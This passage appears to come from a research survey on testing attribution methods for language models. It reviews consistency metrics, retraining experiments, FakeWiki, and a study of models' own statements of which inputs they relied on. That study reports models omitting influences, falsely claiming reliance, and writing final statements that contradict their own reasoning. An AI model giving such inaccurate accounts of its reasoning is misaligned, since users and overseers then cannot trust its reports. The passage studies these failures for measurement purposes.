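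Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave unusual traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal states of models before and after such training. In 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the differences clearly revealed the subject of the training, much more strongly than would be realistic for ordinary training on varied data. An attribution method that used internal states could score well on WMDP-Cyber++ by detecting such traces, then fail on facts learned in the usual way.

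Narrow training may also damage other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that tests of interpretability methods may not generalise if the model is damaged. For example, a model that became worse at reading its context would give an attribution method less to detect. To limit this damage, the earlier paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while the later one advises against adding chat data arbitrarily and prefers merging the fine-tuned weights with the originals. For WMDP-Cyber++, it would help to test whether the fine-tuned models can still read invented facts from a passage as well as the original models can.

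Another objection is that comparing the original and fine-tuned models requires access to their weights, which users of commercial systems don't have. Trinh and colleagues reply that only the people who evaluate attribution methods need this access, and that users can then choose a method that has passed the test. This is reasonable if a method's results on open models also hold for the commercial one. That needs checking, since attention scores did well on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini.

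### Removing texts from training

Researchers who trace answers back to training data encountered the difference between what a model was trained on and what it uses to answer several years earlier. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced two test sets, one with real facts and one with invented ones. For each question, the correct sources were the training examples that state the fact being asked about.

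*TRAK* (2023), which presents an attribution method of the same name, tested what happens without those sources by retraining a small language model with some of the texts missing, then asking it questions the original model had answered correctly. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy considerably, but removing the texts that state the facts did not, perhaps because the model could combine other facts to get the answer. The official labels correctly identified which texts stated a fact, but were a poor guide to which texts the model had learned it from.

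The texts that most influence a model's answer and the texts that state the fact may overlap more as models improve. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that the most influential texts stated the fact more often for larger and longer-trained models. Even for the largest model tested, though, texts chosen for their influence had much more effect on the answer's probability than texts that stated the fact.

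*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, October 2026) applies this lesson in its test of *tabular foundation models*, which make predictions from tables and learn mostly from artificial datasets. A program generated 5,000 of these datasets and recorded how it made each one, including any missing values or misleading patterns. The researchers say this known provenance "is not itself causal ground truth", since two datasets made in the same way can have very different effects on the model.

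They therefore measure the effect separately by retraining. If $S$ is a set of training datasets and $B$ is the model's performance, the *removal effect* is the average loss in performance when the model trains from scratch without $S$:

$$\tau_B(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(\text{all data}) - B(\text{all data except } S)\big]$$

The average is over random seeds, and the architecture and number of training steps stay the same. Removing the top 5% of training datasets, as ranked by *influence functions*, which use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each training example, lowered the model's mean AUROC on 22 real datasets by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003. The ranking was therefore informative about which datasets mattered, although the effects are small.

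Bouadi and colleagues then looked at datasets with a *shortcut*, a misleading pattern that a model may learn to rely on. They compared how well four attribution methods found these datasets with how well the methods picked out the ones that mattered. The first column of results gives the share of shortcut datasets in a method's top 5% relative to their share overall. The second shows how much more damage removing a method's highest-ranked shortcut datasets did than removing random ones.

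| Method | Shortcut datasets in top 5%, relative to overall share | Extra loss from removing its top choices |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal states | 1.00 | −0.002 |

TracIn, another gradient-based method, was best at finding datasets with the right provenance, while influence functions were best at finding the ones that had an effect. The gap between them in the last column is only 0.007, and with so few runs the order could be due to chance. The case for measuring provenance and effect separately doesn't depend on that order, because the datasets compared in the second column all have the same provenance label, which can't record any difference in their effects.

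The effect of removing training data also depends on the training procedure. Bouadi and colleagues note that the effect of removing a group may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each member separately, for example when two datasets teach the same thing.

In tests of context attribution, retraining would let a researcher remove a fact from the model's memory as well as from the context. For one passage, there are four cases, depending on whether the model trained on it and whether it is in the context. If the model fails only when the passage is missing from both the training data and the context, then either source is enough and the model needs at least one. As with deleting text, though, this doesn't show which source the model used when it had both.

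## Consistency across model versions and changed inputs

For WMDP-Cyber++, Trinh and colleagues also run a test that needs no labels for where each segment came from. They give the same question and context to two versions of a model, the original and one fine-tuned on the retain collection, and check whether an attribution method ranks the segments in the same order for both. Separately, they check whether the segments the method ranks highest help the original model answer correctly.

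### BCS, CAC and APS

The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) uses only the original version. Trinh and colleagues measure its accuracy $A$ on the multiple-choice questions under four conditions: with no context, with the full context, with only the $k$ segments that the method ranked highest ("top"), and with everything except those $k$ ("rest"). From these they calculate

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

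Sufficiency is 1 when the top segments alone help as much as the full context. Necessity is 1 when removing them loses all of the context's benefit. BCS is the geometric mean of the two:

$$\text{BCS} = \sqrt{\text{sufficiency} \times \text{necessity}}$$

Like the top-k drop, BCS removes text, but it counts correct answers, so it doesn't change when only the probability of some wording changes. Duplicated evidence can still distort it. If either of two segments is enough for the right answer, the top-ranked one has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. BCS is then 0 for $k = 1$ and can be 1 for $k = 2$, although the method's ranking is the same.

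*Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares the rankings from the two versions by *rank-biased overlap*. Let $O_d$ be the share of segments that the top $d$ places of both rankings have in common. Then

$$\text{CAC} = (1 - \rho) \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \rho^{\,d-1} O_d$$

Trinh and colleagues use $\rho = 0.5$ for their main results, which gives agreement on first place a weight of 0.5, agreement on the top two 0.25, agreement on the top three 0.125, and so on. Identical rankings have a CAC of 1.

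The *attribution preservation score* (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC:

$$\text{APS} = \frac{2 \times \text{BCS} \times \text{CAC}}{\text{BCS} + \text{CAC}}$$

Despite its name, APS doesn't test whether an attribution survives a rewording of the context, because both versions of the model read identical text.

These are the results for $k = 3$, which is half of the six segments in each context:

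| Model | Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ContextCite | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| | TracLLM | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
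| | AttriBoT | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| | TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

On Qwen3-8B, TracLLM's BCS is $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.49} = 0.65$. With its CAC of 0.34, the APS is $2 \times 0.65 \times 0.34 / 0.99 = 0.45$. TokenShapley has a lower BCS of 0.53 but a higher CAC of 0.42, so its APS is $2 \times 0.53 \times 0.42 / 0.95 = 0.47$. TokenShapley's APS is higher because a harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers, which for both methods is the CAC.

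CAC ranges from 0.34 to 0.56 across the three models. Trinh and colleagues conclude that attribution rankings depend on information already stored in the model as well as on the context.

### What an uninformed ranking would score

Trinh and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't report how a random ranking would do. The calculations below follow from their definitions but are not in their paper.

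CAC falls steeply after small changes at the top of a ranking. If two rankings differ only in the order of their first two segments, they disagree at depth 1 and agree at every other depth, but CAC still drops from 1 to 0.5.

For two unrelated rankings of six segments, the expected agreement at depth $d$ is $d/6$. From the sixth place on, both lists contain the same segments and the agreement is 1. The expected CAC is therefore

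$$\sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{1}{2^d} \cdot \frac{d}{6} + \frac{1}{2^6} \approx 0.33$$

The lowest published values, 0.34 for AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3-8B, are about what shuffling the segments would give. ContextCite's 0.56 on Qwen3-32B is clearly higher. If agreement below first place were due to chance, a value of 0.56 would mean that both versions ranked the same segment first in about 55% of contexts. A value of 0.34 would mean they did so in about 19%, compared with 17% by chance.

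The chance level also depends on $\rho$. Trinh and colleagues repeated the comparison with $\rho = 0.8$ and found that the methods compare in much the same way. Random rankings score about 0.61 at that setting, so a higher CAC than at the original setting does not indicate better agreement.

BCS has a chance level too when $k = 3$, because removing three of the six segments leaves three. Three segments picked at random do as well on average as the three left over, so sufficiency and necessity add up to 1 and BCS is at most 0.5. In the table, the two add up to 1.35 and 1.44 for TracLLM on the Qwen models, well above chance. For ContextCite on those models they add up to 1.02 and 0.97, so its top three segments were about as useful as three picked at random.

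A method can get a high APS through consistency alone, even though Trinh and colleagues combined BCS with CAC in this score to prevent that. For example, a method could rank segments by their position in the context. The segments are in random order, so its top three would be a random choice. If three random segments provide between 20% and 80% of the context's benefit, its BCS is between 0.4 and 0.5. Its CAC is 1, because positions don't change when the model does. Its APS is therefore between 0.57 and 0.67, which is higher than any APS in the paper, where the maximum over all models and values of $k$ is 0.48.

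Embedding similarity has the same advantage. It ignores the model under study, so its ranking for a given answer is the same before and after fine-tuning. Adding it to the comparison would show how much of a good APS a method can get without any information about the model.

### Small numbers and tied scores

The published figures also seem to be based on few questions. For Llama-3-8B, all 18 sufficiency and necessity values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM match multiples of 1/8 after rounding, and for Qwen3-8B, all 24 values match multiples of 1/43. The denominator of both ratios is the number of extra questions the model gets right with the full context, so it may be as low as 8 for Llama-3-8B and 43 for Qwen3-8B. If so, a single question would change Llama's sufficiency by 0.125, enough to account for the difference between 0.38 and 0.50 in the table. Either the researchers tested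 a small sample, or the context helped with very few of the 1,987 questions.

Ties could also distort CAC. ContextCite and TracLLM often give several segments in a context a score of exactly zero. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that sorting tied items by a fixed criterion, such as a document's number, inflates the similarity between two lists, because tied items then appear in the same order in both. In an extreme case, a method gives all six segments a score of zero on both versions of the model. CAC is then 1 if a program lists ties in their original order, but 0.33 under Corsi and Urbano's version of the measure, which averages over all possible orders of the tied items.

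### Whether a faithful ranking should survive fine-tuning

Trinh and colleagues treat a low CAC as a fault in the attribution method. They argue that if a segment contributes to an answer, it still contributes after the model has learned the segment's content, so its score should not change. But they also describe an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together, and fine-tuning changes the model.

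Suppose a question requires two facts, one in segment A and the other in segment B, and fine-tuning teaches the model only the fact in A. Before fine-tuning, removing A lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.0 and removing B lowers it by 1.5. Afterwards, removing A lowers it by only 0.1, while removing B still lowers it by 1.5. A ranking that correctly reflects these effects must move B above A, so its CAC is 0.5. A method that kept A first would have a CAC of 1 but would be wrong about the fine-tuned model.

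Trinh and colleagues say they adopt the definition of contributive attribution, which is always relative to one model. By this definition, low consistency across model versions may be correct. Caraker and colleagues' impossibility result about retrained models also suggests this.

The premise works much better for corroborative attribution, which doesn't depend on the model. It is also reasonable if fine-tuning weakens every segment's effect by the same proportion, which would lower the scores without changing their order. Trinh and colleagues aim to recognise the knowledge a segment carries, which is close to corroboration, but none of the four methods they test was designed for that.

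Fine-tuning also shifted the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM towards lower values, but hardly changed the distribution of TokenShapley's scores. The first three methods delete text, so their scores should fall when a model needs the context less. TokenShapley's CAC is only 0.42 to 0.46 because, although its scores were much the same after fine-tuning, it assigned them to different segments.

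Some of the disagreement between rankings may be unrelated to the model's knowledge of the segments. If each version is scored on its own answer, and fine-tuning changed the answer, the two rankings explain different answers. Fine-tuning on any text might also reorder segments with similar scores. A control would be to fine-tune a third version on unrelated text and calculate its CAC with the original. Only a CAC below the control's would be evidence that learning the segments' content had changed the ranking.

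### One ranking cannot pass both tests

Trinh and colleagues want a method to rank segments consistently and to reveal which segments the model trained on. Source separation precision (SSP) measures how well a method does the second. The two aims conflict when a method produces only one ranking.

The original model was trained on neither collection, so its ranking should contain no information about which segments will later be in the training data. If the fine-tuned model's ranking is identical, it doesn't either. A method with a CAC of 1 should therefore have an SSP of about 0.5 when the labels depend on the order of the segments.

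The reverse is also true. To separate the sources perfectly, a method has to rank all three withheld segments above the three from the training data, or the other way round. On average, only half of the original model's top one, two or three segments will be withheld ones, so the agreement at these depths can be at most 0.5. At depths four, five and six it can reach 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Weighting these values as CAC does gives

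$$\frac{0.5}{2} + \frac{0.5}{4} + \frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{0.75}{16} + \frac{0.9}{32} + \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.54$$

So a perfect separator would have an average CAC of no more than about 0.54, and Trinh and colleagues would count it as inconsistent. (It could do better if the original model already ranked the security texts above the general ones, since the two collections differ in subject.)

The four methods had low CAC and near-chance SSP. Their rankings changed after fine-tuning, but the changes did not show what the model had trained on. Noise, a change in the answer or a general effect of fine-tuning could each explain this.

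A method could pass both tests by giving each segment two scores. One would measure how well the segment's content supports the answer, which should stay the same after fine-tuning. The other would measure how much the model relied on the segment's text, which may change. Trinh and colleagues similarly recommend that future methods measure a segment's contribution from both the context and the weights.

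### Repeating the same measurement

A method that uses random ablations may give a different ranking each time it runs, even with the same model and text. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite's rankings of text blocks were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations, so they reported only averages. A low CAC for ContextCite could partly reflect this instability. Running ContextCite twice on the same model version would show how much the instability contributes.

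A more repeatable method isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) tested ways of estimating Shapley values for five documents, few enough that they could also calculate the exact values. They ran each estimator ten times. The estimator that pairs every random subset of documents with its complement varied least between runs. Another, which averages many smaller fits, varied more but came closer to the exact values, so they chose it.

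Sampling makes a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 answer questions from saved web searches and recorded which pages it cited. When they generated answers again from exactly the same text, 15% of the outcomes changed, meaning that the answer now cited a page it had not cited before, or no longer cited one that it had. Researchers who test changed inputs have to find a larger effect than this before they can attribute it to the change. The attribution methods that Trinh and colleagues tested avoid this noise by holding the answer fixed.

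### Reordering the passages

Moving a passage can change its attribution score even when the method is faithful. The passage's content stays the same, but the model may rely more on passages that come first, and a faithful score should reflect that. Knowing how strongly models respond to order helps in interpreting such a change.

Comparing citation rates across search positions exaggerates the effect of position, because search engines put more relevant pages first. In Selvam and Ghosh's data, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the search results and 42.8% of those in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers found 113 pairs of pages in which both pages came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, left everything else as it was, and had the model answer again. Being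 higher raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but did not raise it in a separate confirmation.

Shapley scores also seem to depend much more on a document's content than on its position, at least in short contexts. Randl and colleagues gave three models ten short documents per question in different orders and measured how strongly each document's position correlated with its score. A positive correlation means that earlier documents scored higher.

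| Order of the documents | Rank correlation, 18 combinations of search system, model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Five retrieved documents, then five random ones | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Five random documents, then five retrieved ones | −0.46 to −0.05 |
| Ten retrieved documents, shuffled | −0.02 to 0.24 |

The scores followed the relevant documents when these moved from the beginning to the end. Randl and colleagues conclude that the models don't favour early documents in contexts this short, but there seems to be a small preference. If position had no effect, the second row would mirror the first. Instead, the correlations are weaker in all 18 cases when the relevant documents come last. When the documents were shuffled, 17 of the 18 correlations were positive. The experiment can't show whether this preference comes from the models or the scores.

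Another option is to remove order altogether. *PICASO* (2025) has a model process each passage separately and then combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on their order. Leave-one-out scores picked the relevant passage 73% of the time with this technique and 69% with the passages joined. Most of the gain seems to come from processing the passages separately, since a version that does depend on order reached 72.5%. The paper attributes the gain to order-independence.

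### Rewording the text

Attribution scores are less stable when the wording changes. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the sets of important words before and after small changes to a prompt. The *Jaccard index*, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their words. The test used only ten prompts, and the models are old.

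*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) presents a method for finding which turns in a conversation led a model to an unsafe answer. After the researchers paraphrased each of the user's turns, the correlation between the old and new scores averaged 0.42. But the rate at which the method flagged turns in conversations with no evidence that a turn had led to an unsafe answer only rose from 26.6% to 27.0%. An average error rate can therefore stay nearly the same while the scores within individual conversations change a great deal.

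Such instability would be a serious problem for someone who relies on a single explanation, but it may come partly from the model. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote one page in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the same facts. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), and the competing page lost almost none. The wording also differed somewhat between the versions, so layout alone may not be the cause. If a model gives a page more credit because of its form, a faithful attribution method should report the change.

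### Repeating a passage

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) try to separate the attribution method's instability from the model's. They duplicate, paraphrase or reorder parts of a prompt, use only the changes that leave the answer the same, and count any change in the scores as instability of the explanation.

An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model used the same text. If two passages state the same fact and their order is swapped, a model that relies on whichever comes first will give the same answer from a different passage. A faithful method would then attribute the answer to that passage, and this consistency test would count the change as an error.

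The comparison used 20 questions and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. RISE, the method Sengupta and colleagues propose, scores each part of the prompt by how much information it adds to all the others.

| Method | Rank correlation, before and after | Overlap of the top five | Credit split between duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the prompt | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
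| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The removal method had the most stable ranking, but in a typical example it gave 92% of the credit to the question and almost none to the passages. Removing the question makes any sensible answer unlikely, so the question ranks first however the passages change. Sengupta and colleagues rightly call this stability misleading. They explain RISE's low stability as the intended result of moving credit away from repeated text. That may be so, but any unstable method could be explained the same way, and attention did better than RISE on their measure of splitting.

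Sengupta and colleagues prove that RISE, like leave-one-out, gives two exact copies of a passage a score of zero each. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. This can't hold when the added text is an exact copy, because the original passage's score then falls to zero.

When a fact appears more than once in the context, it makes more sense to require a constant total score across the copies than a constant score for each one. ContextCite kept the total roughly constant in the test by Yuan and colleagues, so a consistency test that checked only the marked passage would report a failure, while one that added up the copies' scores would not.

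### FakeWiki

A test with a known source can measure accuracy and stability together. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built such a test in *DataDignity*, for attribution to training documents rather than passages in the context. Their dataset, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and ideas. They further trained nine open models on these articles, then asked each model short questions about the content. The task is to identify the article each answer came from.

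To stop methods from succeeding by matching words, the researchers added paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and *anti-documents*. An anti-document keeps an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omits or changes the facts needed for the answers.

Each question also appears in five forms. The first is the plain question. The second replaces many of its words with unrelated ones and supplies a key, the third sets it inside a role-play, the fourth surrounds it with irrelevant text, and the fifth asks it indirectly. The article with the answer is the same in all five, so an accurate method should keep finding it.

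The table shows how often a correct source was among the ten highest-ranked documents, averaged over the nine models. The first results column gives the score of the best of eleven text-search methods for each model and question type. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison of the model's internal states. ScoringModel is a small network that Li and colleagues trained to match answers with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. They tested it on articles that were not in its training data.

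| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

ScoringModel did best on average for every type of question, but its accuracy fell by more than three quarters when the question was indirect. Results on plain questions are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will do on other types.

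Part of the drop occurs because changing the question also changes the model's answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, one search method given only the answer found a source 3.7% of the time for plain questions and 35.7% of the time when words had been replaced. Since the search method was the same, the answers in the second case must have contained more clues. Conversely, if an indirect question prevents the model from recalling the fact, its answer may have no source to find.

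The article that states a fact may not be the text that the model's answer depended on, as in TRAK's retraining experiment. Li and colleagues warn against treating a high-ranked document as a definite cause.

Within these limits, FakeWiki penalises methods that CAC would reward for returning the same articles whatever the question. A method that always returned the same ten articles would be perfectly consistent, but it would find the right article about 0.3% of the time.

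## Checking a model's own statement of what it relied on

A user can ask the model which of its sources it relied on instead of calculating scores. The reply is also an attribution, and like a citation added after the fact, it can be wrong. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test such replies by having each model end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and lists any supplied information the answer depends on, or "none" if the model answered from its own knowledge. They call an accurate statement of this kind *self-attribution*.

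### Labels from regenerated answers

Zhou and colleagues test whether a piece of information mattered by recording the model's answer with the information present, then removing the information and having the model answer the question four more times. The model writes a new answer each time, along with any reasoning before it, whereas removal tests based on probability keep the original answer fixed. Since the original reasoning is not kept, the model can't read the content of a deleted document there.

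Let $a$ be the answer with the information present, $a_s$ the answer the information points to, and $c$ the number of the four later answers that match $a_s$. The label is

$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} \text{influential} & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a_s \text{ and } c \le 1 \\ \text{non-influential} & \text{if } a \text{ does not match } a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3 \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

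In the table, the first and third rows are real cases from Qwen3-8B, and the other two are invented variations.

| Question | User's suggestion | Answer with it | Four answers without it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did Patrick Duffy play in *Dallas*? | J.R. Ewing | J.R. Ewing | Bobby Ewing, four times | Influential |
| The same | J.R. Ewing | Bobby Ewing | Bobby Ewing, four times | Non-influential |
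| How many houses are in a game of Monopoly? | 32 | 32 | 32, four times | Non-influential |
| The same | 32 | 32 | 32 twice, 30 twice | Unscored |

### Two kinds of error

An *omission* is a failure to credit information that influenced the answer. In the *Dallas* case, Qwen3-8B took the wrong name from the user but wrote "none" when stating what it had relied on. A *false attribution* credits information that had no influence. In the real Monopoly case, the model credited the user and added that it would not have given the answer without the user's information, although it had done so four times out of four.

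Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because suggestions seldom change the answers of strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases among about 3,400 responses, so always writing "none" would have been right about 96% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, which gives the two kinds of case equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate})$$

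A model that always credits the information, never credits it or credits it at random scores 0.5.

### Eleven frontier models

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, from a user who was "really not sure". Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. These are six of the models:

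| Model | Influential cases | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Nine of the eleven models credited between 1% and 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 scored highest, but non-influential suggestions were so common that it credited roughly 700 of them and about 150 influential ones. When it credited the user, the suggestion had mattered only about one time in six.

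The kind of source also made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited user suggestions in 8% of the cases where they influenced its answer. It credited an answer key in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer, and in none of the others. When a neutral note in the same place gave the answer, the model credited the note almost every time, whether or not it had influenced the answer.

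Models may also interpret "depends on" more broadly than the researchers do. Zhou and colleagues gave three open models a stricter instruction to name only information without which the answer would be different. Qwen3-8B still credited only about a fifth of influential suggestions, while Qwen3-14B credited nearly all of them and almost half of the suggestions that weren't influential. The stricter wording changed how often these models credited a source more than how accurately they did. The frontier models weren't tested with this instruction, and it might have helped some of them.

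A model that omits an influence in one response may disclose it in another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes an experiment that sampled a model's reasoning many times. With 16 samples, one small model's disclosure rate for a hint attributed to a professor approached 0.9. For hints given as black squares or metadata, extra samples made little difference. Users normally see one response, though, so an omission there still leaves them uninformed.

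Models also underestimate the effect of their inputs when they have to predict it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compared predicted and actual changes in the answers of models that take both pictures and text. The actual change was larger than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons with varied wording, and smaller in four.

### Training the final statement

CREDIT is Zhou and colleagues' method for training models to write more accurate statements. It has four steps:

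1. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.
2. Four answers without the information determine the label. The researchers drop unscored cases.
3. A program rewrites the final statement to match the label and leaves the reasoning and the answer as they were.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses, using LoRA.

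On a test set of 105 questions with user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B. For two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.62 to 0.85. On the questions that the frontier models answered, all four models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, higher than any frontier model, although the frontier models had no training for this task.

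Qwen3-8B also served for the controls:

| Training | Text examined | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Final statement | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Shuffled labels | Final statement | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Acknowledgment in the reasoning | Final statement | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Acknowledgment in the reasoning | Reasoning | 20% | 32% | 0.74 |
| CREDIT | Final statement | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

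In the shuffled-label control, each training example received the statement from another example. The model learned to write the line, but it credited 22% of suggestions whether or not they had mattered. CREDIT's improvement therefore depends on the labels, not just on practice with the format.

The other control added a sentence acknowledging influential suggestions to the reasoning in the training examples. The trained model acknowledged such suggestions fairly well in its reasoning but never in its final statement. The training examples kept their original final statements, many of which were "none", so Zhou and colleagues repeated the training without having the model learn from those statements. The final statement still scored 0.50.

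Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became much better at answering this question but still tended not to mention the word when they explained the decision. Rewarding the models for mentioning the word only when it had mattered did improve their explanations.

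Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which open models gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. The 55.4% figure may be too high, because words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear in long reasoning for other reasons. Young also counted every one of these answers as influenced by the hint, although a model might have made the same mistake without it.

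CREDIT can make a model's final statement disagree with its reasoning. The reasoning often contains a draft of the statement. Among responses with a draft, the final version contradicted it in 26% of cases after training, up from 2% before. In one example, the question was which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a metadata tag gave the answer as Fidel Castro instead of Leon Trotsky. Qwen3-8B answered Castro and credited the tag in its draft, but wrote "none" in its final statement.

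Training did not include metadata, and CREDIT only partly generalized to new types of information. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on long FaithEval passages that argue for wrong answers, but barely changed for notes in the system prompt. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

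### Agreement without dependence

Users can see whether an answer matches their suggestion. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match needs no training, yet on the large question set it beat CREDIT for both DeepSeek models, by 0.87 to 0.80 and 0.82 to 0.79. The rule does well because a model rarely arrives at the suggested wrong answer on its own.

But this rule treats all matching answers alike, so its balanced accuracy on them is always 0.5. The two Qwen models and the smaller DeepSeek model scored 0.49 to 0.68 on these answers before CREDIT and 0.69 to 0.82 after it. These lower figures better measure how much the statement adds for a user who has already read the answer.

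### How far to trust the labels

Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the trained Qwen3-8B's errors, 50 each, and questioned the influence label in eight. In seven of those, the problem was whether two answers matched. For example, a user suggested "raindrops" and the model adopted it. Without the suggestion, the model answered "rain" three times and "raindrops" once. The program comparing the answers counted only "raindrops" as a match, so the suggestion was labeled influential.

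The sample contained only cases in which the label and the model's statement disagreed, so eight in 100 is not the error rate for all labels. It left out any case in which a wrong label agreed with a wrong statement.

Four answers are also a small sample. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time without any suggestion, the chance of at most one match in four is

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^4 + 4\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^4 = \tfrac{5}{16} \approx 31\%$$

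The chance of at least three matches is the same. So when the model adopts the suggestion on such a question, the case is left unscored 38% of the time and otherwise gets one of the two labels at random.

Such questions seem to be uncommon. About 1% to 6% of cases went unscored, and in a simulation that drew four new answers for each case, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. A single answer without the suggestion reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is slightly optimistic because that answer was one of the original four. Rerunning the model without the information is therefore a more accurate check than the model's own statement, for anyone who can do it. With several sources, the check needs at least one new run per source.

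### Answers the model would have given anyway

Zhou and colleagues stress that "influence" means the answer depends on the context, not that the model relied on it internally. Suppose the model took the number 32 from the user's message but would have produced it from memory without the message. The message is labelled "non-influential", so crediting the user counts as a false attribution even though the number did come from the user. Only the added claim that the model would not have answered 32 without the message is false. Like other removal tests, this one misses the model's use of the context when the model could also have answered from memory.

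In a similar case among the reviewed errors, the model didn't recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and wrote in its reasoning that it would go with a search result. Without that result, it gave the same answer in three of four attempts, so the label was "non-influential". The label describes what the model usually does, so it may not match a single response.

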